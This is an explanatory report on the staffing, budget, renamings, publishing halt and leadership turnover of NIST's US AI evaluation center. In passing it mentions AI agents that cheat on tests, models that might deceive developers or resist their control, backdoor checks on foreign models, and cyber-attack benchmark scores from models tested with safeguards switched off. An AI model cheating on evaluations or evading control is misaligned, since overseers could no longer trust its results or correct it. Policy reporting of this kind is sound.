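The last row matters most for a young office, because new permanent employees normally start in that category. The center could hardly have grown in those months, whatever its budget. This may also help explain why NIST left a quarter of its FY2025 AI appropriation uncommitted.

The freeze allowed exemptions, including for national security. NIST was advertising jobs at the center by December 2025, so it must have had some form of approval, but it has not said which. The White House had also told agencies to plan for no more than one hire for every four departures, according to AIP's *The Week of Mar 3 2025* (2025). If NIST applied that ratio across the agency, its 700 departures would have allowed about 175 hires, and it could have given a few of those to the center even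 if no one there had left.

### Fewer positions but more FTEs

NIST's tables show positions in its research account falling between FY2025 and FY2026 while full-time equivalents (FTEs) rise, which seems to contradict the claim that the agency is shrinking.

| Research account (STRS) | FY2025, actual | FY2026, planned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 2,675 | 2,450 | −225 |
| FTEs | 2,218 | 2,281 | +63 |
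| Difference | 457 | 169 | −288 |

NIST can cut positions and still increase its FTEs because it can abolish vacant positions without losing staff. In FY2025 it had 457 more positions than FTEs. Cutting 225 positions and filling more of the remaining ones would raise FTEs from 83% of positions to 93%.

But the table compares an actual figure for FY2025 with a planned one. The FY2025 figure also doesn't fully reflect the losses, because someone who left at the end of March still counts as half an FTE, and someone who took deferred resignation should count until their pay stopped. NIST therefore probably began FY2026 with fewer than 2,218 people in the account.

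That makes the plan hard to believe. If the account paid 2,150 people on 1 October 2025 and hiring was steady, NIST would need about 2,410 by the end of September 2026 to average 2,281 over the year. That would be a net gain of 260 people during a hiring freeze. But Zhang reports that staff numbers at the science agencies were still falling in January 2026. The 2,281 FTEs are better read as the most work NIST had planned to pay for than as a forecast of its headcount.

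The FTEs for individual programs need even more caution. In six of the account's nine research programs, including AI, FY2025 FTEs equal 83% of positions. Real vacancy rates would rarely be so similar, so NIST may have estimated the FTEs by applying one rate to each program. If so, the 67 FTEs reported for AI don't show whether the AI program lost more or fewer people than other programs did.

### The administration's reasons

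Courts rejected the government's claim that it dismissed probationary staff across agencies for poor performance. Judge Alsup called this justification a "total sham", according to Government Executive (2025), and Judge Bredar found no individual assessments behind the dismissals. At NIST, Commerce seems to have chosen whom to dismiss by job rather than performance. Losses were concentrated in the CHIPS offices, technical staff were apparently safe, and some CHIPS employees stayed because their work was unfinished.

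The government's lawyers also argued that political appointees at each agency had made the decisions without orders from OPM. Alsup disagreed (Zhang 2025, *Judges Order Immediate Re-hiring of Fired Probationary Employees*). The argument fits NIST better than the government as a whole, since Commerce dismissed 73 people when it could have dismissed 497. But it did so after Alsup's ruling of 27 February, so its restraint in March is weak evidence of how much choice agencies had before then.

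A broader aim was to save money. In his order of 11 February 2025 on shrinking the workforce, Trump wrote of eliminating "waste, bloat, and insularity". At the $203,000 a year in pay and benefits that NIST assumes for new AI staff, 73 people would cost about $15 million a year. NIST budgets for the CHIPS program separately, so dismissing the 31 people outside that program would save its regular budget only about $6 million, or 0.5%. Dismissing an institute of about 20 people would have saved about $4 million.

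The case for cutting the institute in particular was about policy. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) connected the planned dismissals with Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris the week before, where he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Supporters could argue that removing the more cautious staff would speed up AI development. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, answers that NIST mostly carries out policies that others set. The administration later kept the office and gave it new instructions, which fits his view better.

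### The critics' warnings

Critics expected the dismissals to destroy the institute, which Meyer called "effectively done for". In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, argued that most of NIST's experts on catastrophic AI risks had only recently left the private sector, so the cuts would remove the people the government most needed. He correctly called the savings trivial, as they would have been about 0.35% of NIST's budget. The mass dismissal he warned about did not happen, though his description of the danger was reasonable.

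Frazier was less careful about numbers, treating the planned dismissals as a loss of about 500 AI experts, more than twice the number of people who earned AI doctorates in 2022. But most of the 497 people on the list were not AI experts. They included many CHIPS staff and 74 postdocs from across NIST, and the agency's whole AI budget line had only 81 positions.

The more general warning, that NIST would lose expertise, proved much more accurate. In April 2025, 22 House members wrote to Lutnick that deferred resignations were already reducing what NIST could do, according to Machine Design's *NIST Staffing Cuts Raise Congressional Concern* (2025). They also feared formal layoffs, which NIST never completed, but staff kept leaving anyway.

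NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which runs the agency's long-standing AI measurement program, lost about 89 people, nearly a quarter of its staff, and had 289 left in early 2026, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The laboratory also checks the encryption products that the government buys. David Hawes, who manages that program, said it had cut its backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, but would have done much better without the recent losses.

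Kevin Stine, the laboratory's director, said that having fewer people had forced it to concentrate on priorities such as critical and emerging technologies, which include AI. This focus probably protected the center from some of the pressure on the rest of NIST.

Losses outside the center could still affect it. Across the science agencies, Zhang found the largest losses in administration and program management. An office of about 20 people depends on colleagues outside it to process its hires and contracts. If NIST followed the same pattern, the center could have taken longer to hire engineers even without losing any.

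## The June 2025 renaming and the work added afterwards

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, he kept its agreements with developers and its model tests, added assessments of foreign models, and dropped safety as a stated aim. He announced no new money or staff. In July the White House gave the center many more tasks, and the center published more while its annual appropriation stayed at up to $10 million. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing test results, but it has since published three assessments of Chinese models.

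### What Lutnick changed

Before the change, the institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models. In early 2025 it released draft guidelines on managing AI risks, including the use of AI to make biological weapons, according to the news report *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*. The table compares that work with the six tasks in the Commerce Department statement of 3 June.

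| | Before June 2025 | Lutnick's instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | OpenAI and Anthropic, from 2024 | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Kept |
| Model tests | Tests before and after release, some with the UK's institute | Unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" to national security | Kept, with a narrower focus |
| Guidelines | Drafts on preventing misuse | Guidelines on security, and help with voluntary standards | Kept, with a narrower focus |
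| Foreign models | No known published assessments | Assess their abilities, spread, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| International work | Hosted a network of similar institutes | Resist "burdensome" foreign rules and secure US dominance of standards | New purpose |
| Safety | In the name, and the main aim | Not mentioned | Dropped |

Lutnick's statement uses the word "safety" only in the office's old name. It gives cyber, biological and chemical threats as examples of demonstrable risks, so the center can study others, but "demonstrable" favors dangers that testers can already show. The risk that a model might deceive its developers or resist their control is harder to fit into that category.

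Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", though the office had no power to regulate anyone. He promised that standards would no longer limit innovators and also said that AI systems would have to meet national security standards. Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School called this language "somewhat contradictory" in an opinion piece the next day (Carvao, 2025).

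The international work changed less in practice than it did formally. The institute had hosted the first meeting of its network in San Francisco in November 2024. The network continued under the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and NIST lists the network's advice on measuring AI among the center's news.

The center's tasks barely changed when it received its third name in autumn 2026. NIST kept all six tasks on the center's page and replaced "AI" with "SI". It also removed two references to its Information Technology Laboratory as the center's partner on standards, and now refers only to "NIST staff".

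Lutnick did not mention money or staff in his statement, and neither did NIST (2025) in the slide on the change that it showed its advisory committee that month. Congress had already settled the FY2025 budget, and hiring across the Commerce Department had almost stopped. Lutnick could have asked NIST to move money from its other laboratory programs to the center, but there is no sign that he did.

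### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published its general AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan*, which gave the center many more tasks. IFP, the think tank that estimated the center's funding, sorted these tasks and those Lutnick had assigned into four groups and estimated the annual cost of doing all the work in each group.

| Kind of work | Examples | Cost, $ million |
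|---|---|---|
| Bring expertise into government | Hire leading researchers, run hackathons, work with the defense research agency DARPA | 3.5 |
| Develop tests and standards | Build tests for weapons risks and backdoors, write standards for secure data centers | 24.6 |
| Monitor AI and run the tests | Test new American and foreign models, track the use of AI abroad, help set up a center for sharing threat reports | 13.7 |
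| Share findings and work with industry | Represent the US in standards bodies, add AI to industry's plans for responding to incidents, help protect companies' technology | 10.2 |

IFP estimated that the four groups would cost $52 million. Computing, contracts and support staff would bring the total to as much as $84 million, more than eight times the center's appropriation. IFP put the cost of a limited version, which would run basic tests and skip many secondary tasks, at $26 million. IFP wants a larger center, so it had some reason to estimate high. But even at half IFP's estimate, the limited version would cost more than $10 million.

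The plan's tasks for the center include studying Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publishing the results "as appropriate". The center is also to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident-response standards cover AI. In May 2026, ten months after the plan came out, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) was still outlining that problem. Cihon works at the center, while Raunak is at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

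The plan recommends these tasks but doesn't legally require them. IFP describes it as a "should" and not a "shall". Ignoring the president's policy would still be risky for a small office in his administration. The plan provided no money.

### More output from a flat appropriation

The center has published more each year. The table draws on NIST's list, which is incomplete and mostly undated, and on other documents that give dates.

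| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | American models, jointly with the UK | DeepSeek (30 September); probably Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V4 Pro (1 May); GLM-5.2 (17 July); Kimi K3, jointly with the UK (23 July); GLM-5.3 (between August and October) |
| Agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | Scale AI (February) | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI (May); GSA; the nonprofit OpenMined |
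| Guidance | First draft on preventing misuse | Second draft on preventing misuse (January) | Statistics for AI tests; monitoring AI after release; responding to incidents (16 October); draft on measuring uplift (24 November) |
| Appropriation for the fiscal year | Up to $10 million | No new amount | Up to $10 million |

The center also kept its oldest agreements, which are with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told reporters in May 2026 that they were "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center had renegotiated them to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

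A count of publications is a rough measure of work, since a short news item and a long evaluation each count once. Growth in publications also doesn't prove that the center became more efficient. The Technology Modernization Fund award probably gave it more to spend in 2025 and 2026 than its appropriation alone. Joint projects also let it share the work. For example, it published the Kimi K3 results with the UK's AI Security Institute only a week after the model's release.

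The center's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much work a single evaluation can take. The Chinese company Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and the center finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. Its staff downloaded the model and ran it on rented processors. They used 12 tests of ability, security and safeguards, eight of which the center had built itself, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

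The same assessment gives reason to doubt IFP's assumption that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update, which is why IFP expects the center to do most of its test building early. All five models in the results scored at least 95% on the three mathematics tests, which the center had made from recent student competitions, so those tests can no longer separate a good model from a better one. If the harder tests become too easy as quickly, the center will have to keep paying for new ones, and IFP's estimate may be too low for later years.

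### What the June 2026 order gave to other agencies

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the government's new cybersecurity tests to other agencies. It put three in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had until 1 August to do two things:

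- develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks
- design the voluntary framework that lets the government see the most capable models early

The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The Federal Register text lists the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA among those officials, but nobody from NIST or the Commerce Department. Commerce has a say only in the broader design of the process and the framework, as one of several departments the lead agencies must consult.

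Formally, the order took no work from the center. Lutnick had assigned it unclassified tests, and the new process is classified. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so biology and chemistry tests stay with the center. In practice, the new process overlaps with the center's work, because cyber tests are a large part of that work and the center's May agreements also allowed it to test models in classified settings. Some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

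A developer might now be able to show the government an unreleased model voluntarily through either the center or the new framework. If its engineers have time for only one, the framework is more attractive because the agencies behind it help choose who gets the model first. The center would then lose access even though its tasks had not changed.

The division of work could also help the center, which could leave the classified cyber work to the NSA and spend more time on other risks. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear which organizations should do some of the technical work, including the new tests. Transformer reported in July that the center was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was then developing, so the agencies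 in charge may have needed its help.

### The halt in publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

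Nobody has published the instruction itself, so it is unclear whether it covered every model, only American ones, or only findings about cyberattacks.

The administration has not given a specific reason for the pause. The Journal linked it to concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the newspaper only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", with many agencies contributing. Her answer might explain why other agencies test models, but it doesn't explain why the center should stop publishing.

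Members of both parties objected. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA should have a leading role in cybersecurity and wanted the two offices to work together. His office's headline, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), is firmer than the letter, which asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible".

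Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, asking for the specific justification for blocking the reports and requesting a reply by 1 September. Neither letter seems to have received a public answer. In November the White House did not respond to specific questions about the center from the Associated Press, whose report ABC News carried.

Cairncross's office has been just as guarded about the new framework. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the office declined in autumn 2026 to release key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the government in September.

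### How the GLM-5.2 assessment fits

The center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's report. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) summarizes the findings, and the full 21-page report is also public. At least two more assessments followed, of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The center had published about three evaluations in the year before the halt, and it then published three more in about four months. The Associated Press was therefore wrong to report in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research".

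The halt most likely covers only reports about American models. All three assessments since June are of Chinese models, which the Action Plan specifically asked the center to evaluate. Alternatively, the halt may have been short and ended before 17 July, or officials may now approve each report separately. The GLM-5.2 report's cover is dated 8 July, but the text gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day it came out. The edits could have come from an outside review or a routine update.

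The center has published no report on an American model since June, but this is weak evidence for any of these explanations because such reports were already rare. Since becoming CAISI, it seems to have published full evaluations only of Chinese models, although it had described some joint security work with OpenAI and Anthropic. The halt may still have blocked reports that were in preparation.

Even a halt limited to American models would be incomplete, because the GLM-5.2 report includes results for three of them. The table shows their results on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

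| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4 |

The center tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so these scores are close to the best the models could do. Officials let the center publish this table's figures five weeks after the halt, which is hard to explain if they ordered the halt to keep the cyber abilities of models like Mythos secret. They may have been more worried about detailed findings, such as ways around a model's safeguards, which would help an attacker much more than a score.

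The center seems to have stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna complained that it had, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on either subject. The center has not said why. The Action Plan called for such results only "as appropriate", so leaving them out does not contradict it, but they were among the few findings specified in the plan.

The center has also continued to issue guidance. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

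### A useful narrowing or a loss of attention to safety

The work on Chinese models is the best argument for Lutnick's change. Few other public bodies can check a foreign developer's claims, and the checks matter to anyone deciding whether to use a model or how strict export controls should be. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that Z.ai could not have trained for.

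The center's results also give Congress a rough measure of how far Chinese models trail American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from the previous December, which suggests a gap of about six months. With about 20 people, the center has to choose its subjects, and cyberattacks and weapons are serious enough to come first. The narrower focus probably also made the center easier for this administration to keep.

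Carvao (2025), however, writing a month after the announcement, described the new name as a sign of a deeper shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition with other countries. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar shift across the government, from safety, such as making AI follow human values, to security, such as protecting AI from attack. Risks that nobody can demonstrate yet could then get no attention until a model causes harm, when it may be too late to develop a test.

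The center's publications support this criticism only in part, because two of them would have suited an office called the AI Safety Institute. An article on its research blog covers AI agents that cheat on tests, a central safety problem because cheating can make the test results meaningless. Its October guide covers incidents that happen while models are being trained and tested, before the public can use them.

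The critics have a stronger case on American models. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in their documents for some of their newest models, credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the center with none. The UK institute has far more money and staff, so the renaming may not be the cause. The center may also have reported problems privately. But its agreements let it test unreleased American models that most outside researchers cannot access, and the public has seen very little of what it found.

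## Directors, departures and the move towards the White House

The center has had a director for less than half the time since the first one took office in February 2024. Two people left the job in 2026, one after about four days. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, has been acting head since July. Two White House officials gained influence over the center that year, according to press reports that rely almost entirely on unnamed sources.

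### Who has led the center

| Period | Head | Length of service | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 to 5 February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly | 12 months | She announced her departure |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | No director, and no publicly named acting head | About 14 months | Commerce chose Collin Burns |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns | About four days | Forced out by the White House, in press accounts; replaced during onboarding, in Commerce's account |
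| Late April to July 2026 | Chris Fall | Three months | He resigned, as Commerce confirmed on 20 July |
| Since July 2026 | Arvind Raman (acting) | Four and a half months by early December | Still in the post |

Kelly, Burns and Fall together served as directors for about 15 of nearly 34 months. In the more than 22 months since Trump returned to office in January 2025, the center has had a director for roughly three and a half.

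### Kelly's departure and the long vacancy

Kelly came from the White House's National Economic Council, where, according to NIST, she had been "a driving force" behind the domestic parts of Biden's executive order on AI. Insurance Journal credits her with overseeing the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that she was leaving on a Wednesday, which must have been 5 February 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's order by then. There is no sign that anyone pushed her out, and appointees often leave when a new president takes office. In a farewell post quoted by Fortune (2025), she wrote that no other group in the government could match the institute's technical skill.

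NIST had no permanent head either. Laurie Locascio had left at the start of the year to lead the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates voluntary standards. Craig Burkhardt, who had been a Commerce Department lawyer under George W. Bush, became NIST's deputy director and acting director. Axios (2025) calculated that he could hold the acting post for 210 days, until about August 2025. According to his official biography, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Craig Burkhardt*, he serves until a new director takes office. Raman did not take office until 30 June 2026. If Burkhardt stayed until then, NIST had an acting head for about 17 months.

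The 210-day limit applies to jobs that need Senate confirmation. The center's director doesn't need confirmation, so Commerce had no legal deadline for replacing Kelly.

NIST does not appear to have named an acting director for the center in those 14 months. Burkhardt was responsible for the center as head of NIST, but somebody else probably ran it from day to day. This may have been Andrew Kane, who introduced the center's work to NIST's advisory committee in March 2026, although his title, chief of staff, doesn't establish that he ran it.

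Vacancies were common across NIST. A June 2025 list of its leadership changes included six acting heads. Among them were the chief financial officer and the chief counsel, whose work matters to any office that needs money or wants to sign an agreement.

The director's post was vacant while the center's work changed most. Lutnick renamed the center and rewrote its tasks four months after Kelly left, and the White House added many more tasks the following month. The center had no director to request money for the new work, though a request might have failed because the administration was then trying to cut NIST's laboratories by 17%.

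### Collin Burns, April 2026

Officials hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director and removed him within days. Accounts differ on whether he started the job, who removed him and why.

| | Press accounts | Commerce's account |
|---|---|---|
| Had he started? | Yes, four days earlier | He was still "in the onboarding process" |
| Who decided? | The White House | The Commerce Department |
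| Why? | He had worked for Anthropic | Commerce wanted to go in a different direction |

The Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized where he had worked, according to MeriTalk. The Hill also attributed his departure to his ties to the company and gave the figure of four days, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

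Commerce's version appeared on 23 April in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) cited people familiar with the matter and quoted a department official who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. According to a correction at the end, the article originally described Burns as leaving the center, which implies that he was already there.

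Burns could have been both four days into the job and still onboarding, because a new federal employee can be on the payroll and at work before finishing the paperwork. The accounts of who made the decision are harder to reconcile. Commerce had chosen him, and the people who hired him almost certainly knew he had worked at Anthropic. A late objection from the White House therefore explains the reversal better than a change of mind within the department, but that explanation rests on press reports, and no official has confirmed it.

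The objection would have come at a bad moment for Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a "supply chain risk". Other parts of the government were less hostile. Mitchell notes that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time.

Putting a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models raises a reasonable concern about conflict of interest. The concern would apply equally to OpenAI, where Burns also worked, but neither summary mentions it. Agencies can also handle such a conflict by keeping an official out of decisions about a former employer.

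### Chris Fall, April to July 2026

Fall was a more conventional choice. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and earlier held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. MeriTalk described him as coming from MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) lists a later job as senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. If that is right, Commerce replaced Burns with someone it already employed, which would explain how it found a successor so quickly.

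Commerce confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July without giving a reason. A department official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had taken office only 20 days earlier, so he must have begun the search almost at once, before Fall's departure was public, which supports the official's account. But when a Commerce spokesman called Fall "the next Director" in April and praised his scientific leadership, the published statement did not mention a temporary arrangement.

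Reports from Fall's three months as director conflict on the center's standing. Johnson wrote in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the White House had made the center one of its main means of judging which models were a real step up in dangerous abilities. But according to PYMNTS, the White House did not name the center among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The reported halt in publishing also happened during these months. Any of this could have made the job less attractive, but there is no evidence that Fall left because of it.

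### Arvind Raman as acting head

Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, directs an agency that had roughly 2,700 people left after the losses of 2025, and is also acting head of an office with about 20. He has now led the office for longer than Fall did. Commerce said in July that it expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". It had not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News, and no announcement appears to have followed by early December.

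The arrangement has one advantage for the center, since Raman now runs it and could also move more laboratory money to it. But nobody below him has the job of arguing for the center. When he plans NIST's spending, he has to weigh it against every other laboratory program, and those programs have full-time heads who can argue for them.

### What happened to the leaders of 2024

Departures below the top are much harder to trace, because the department announced the institute's senior staff when they joined but does not appear to have announced when they left. The table lists the seven leaders named by April 2024, from NIST and the Department of Commerce, and one who arrived later.

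| Person | Post in 2024 | What is known since |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | Left in February 2025 |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | No official word on whether or when she left |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Still at the center in July 2026 |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | No official word |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Andrew Kane was chief of staff by March 2026 |
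| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | No official word; his leave from Stanford was temporary |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | No official word |
| Conrad Stosz | Head of policy, from August | No official word |

Christiano is the only one of the eight documented as still present in 2026, and the evidence is Transformer's reporting. NIST's staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, is less useful. In November 2025, five months after Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, it still gave his title under the old name and used the future tense for the tests he would design. NIST had evidently not updated the page, so it would probably have looked the same if he had left.

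Unlike the others, Tabassi was already a senior NIST scientist before she joined the institute. She had led work on the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI, and had been an associate director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. She could have left the center without leaving NIST. Kane introduced the center's work to the advisory committee in March 2026, but that presentation does not show who else was on the staff.

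At least two of the eight started on temporary arrangements. Reich, a philosopher, was on leave under a Stanford program for academics in public service, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*. MeriTalk reported that Stosz joined in April 2024 on loan from the White House budget office and became permanent that August. An office that starts with leaders on temporary arrangements should expect to lose some of them within a year or two under any president. ABC News mentioned "departures" from the center in November 2026 but gave neither names nor a number, so it is unclear how many people left because their loans ended and how many left because they were unhappy.

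### How control moved in 2026

The center remains part of NIST on paper. What has changed, if the reports are right, is who gives its senior staff instructions.

| Date in 2026 | Reported event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About April | Lutnick invites Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross to co-manage the center | One unnamed senior Commerce official |
| April | The White House forces Burns out | Press reports; Commerce's account differs |
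| June | Officials including Cairncross tell the center to pause public reports | Unnamed sources |
| Early October | Trump picks Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force | On the record |
| 12 October | The administration plans to move three senior officials from the center to the White House | One unnamed White House official |
| 8 November | Officials at the center have been asked to report informally to a White House office | Two unnamed former officials |

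The Information reported both the invitation and the planned transfer, and Reuters summarized its report. Kratsios runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross is the National Cyber Director. According to the report, Lutnick had invited them six months earlier to help manage the center, which would have been around the time Commerce replaced Burns with Fall. The three officials, whose names are not public, would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

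The White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with Commerce. The Commerce official said Lutnick had already offered to share control, which makes his department look cooperative. Both accounts could be true, but each source had a reason to tell the story in a particular way. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment.

The November Associated Press report, carried by ABC News, is less specific about the office and describes a looser arrangement. It could refer to the October plan in progress or to a substitute for it. It does not say how many officials are involved, so it could also be about different people. No later public document or report seems to confirm that the three officials have moved.

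Part of the background is a staff shortage at the White House. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had stepped back from daily work by June, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross's head of policy also planned to leave, which would reduce the administration's technical expertise further. Three experienced people from the center would help fill that gap, and the need for them may have mattered as much as any problem with Commerce.

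Axios also described a dispute between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Moving closer to the White House could therefore bring the center into arguments it has so far mostly avoided.

Clayton's appointment makes the lines of authority harder to follow. He is the Director of National Intelligence, and Trump gave him a task force that will consult consumers, religious groups, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Reuters described his job as coordinating the government's work on AI. The center's staff could plausibly get requests from Raman, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton, and nobody has published whose requests take priority.

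### Effects on hiring, agreements and budget requests

The center's record shows surprisingly little sign of the delays that frequent leadership changes can cause, such as when a new director wants to review plans before approving them, an acting director leaves large decisions to a successor, or outsiders wait to see who will be in charge.

NIST ran a recruitment drive last winter, late in the 14 months without a director. Hiring had stopped by the end of September 2026, under Raman, but a lack of money could explain this just as well as the change of leadership.

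The removal of Burns may have done more harm to recruitment than the vacancy did. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them learned it at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anyone thinking of leaving one of those companies for a federal job now has to consider that a dispute between the government and their former employer could end the job within a week. No candidate has publicly given this as a reason for staying away. Still, Commerce has taken more than four months to fill a post it expected to fill in weeks, and either a lack of willing candidates or indecision about who should control the center would explain the delay.

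The center kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic through Kelly's departure, the change of name and the vacancy in the director's post. It announced a partnership with Scale AI in the month Kelly left, and by March 2026 it also had arrangements with Carnegie Mellon University, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several others, according to NIST. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May, within weeks of Fall's arrival, so the staff had probably done much of the negotiating before he came.

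Continuity among the staff who run the tests probably matters more to a developer than who the director is. The planned transfer is a bigger threat to that continuity than a change of director, because it would take away three senior people at once. The reports do not mention who would pay them while they worked at the White House. If NIST did, the center would lose the use of between $600,000 and $1 million a year, at the staff costs that NIST and IFP assume.

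There is no documented link between the vacancies and the center's budget requests. Soon after Kelly left, NIST sent Congress an FY2026 request that omitted the center, but that request contained no increases for any program. The FY2027 request, which would more than double the center's funding, came out in spring 2026, after the center had been without a director for almost all of the previous year.

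### Independence against influence

Critics of the move fear that political appointees could change or bury the center's findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Critics can point to the halt in publishing as an example, since Cairncross was reportedly one of the officials behind it and would now supervise some of the center's leaders.

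The center was never formally independent, however. A cabinet secretary rewrote its tasks by announcement, and its first director came directly from a president's staff. The Associated Press compares it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and shares the results with the public. That agency also belongs to a cabinet department, and much of its credibility comes from running standard tests and routinely publishing the results, whether or not carmakers like them. By that comparison, a firm rule on publication would protect the center's findings better than keeping its staff out of the White House.

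Besides favoritism towards industry, there is a danger of hostility towards particular developers. In June, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. Axios described them as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other companies. A developer that falls out with the administration might reasonably worry about what happens to a list of its unreleased model's weaknesses once the people who hold it report to the president's advisers. It could then stop sharing its models, though no developer is known to have done so.

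Supporters say the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, since neither Trump's June order nor the Gold Eagle announcement named the center. Staff working for Kratsios and Cairncross would at least hear about such plans earlier, and could object before another agency started building tests the center already had.

An increase in funding is less certain. Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that the center needed more resources, which helps its case, but a year earlier he had described a more limited role for it. He said NIST should produce the standards, after which companies "can do all the evals that they ever imagined", according to FedScoop. A center built on that model would need measurement scientists but not necessarily a large team to test every new release.

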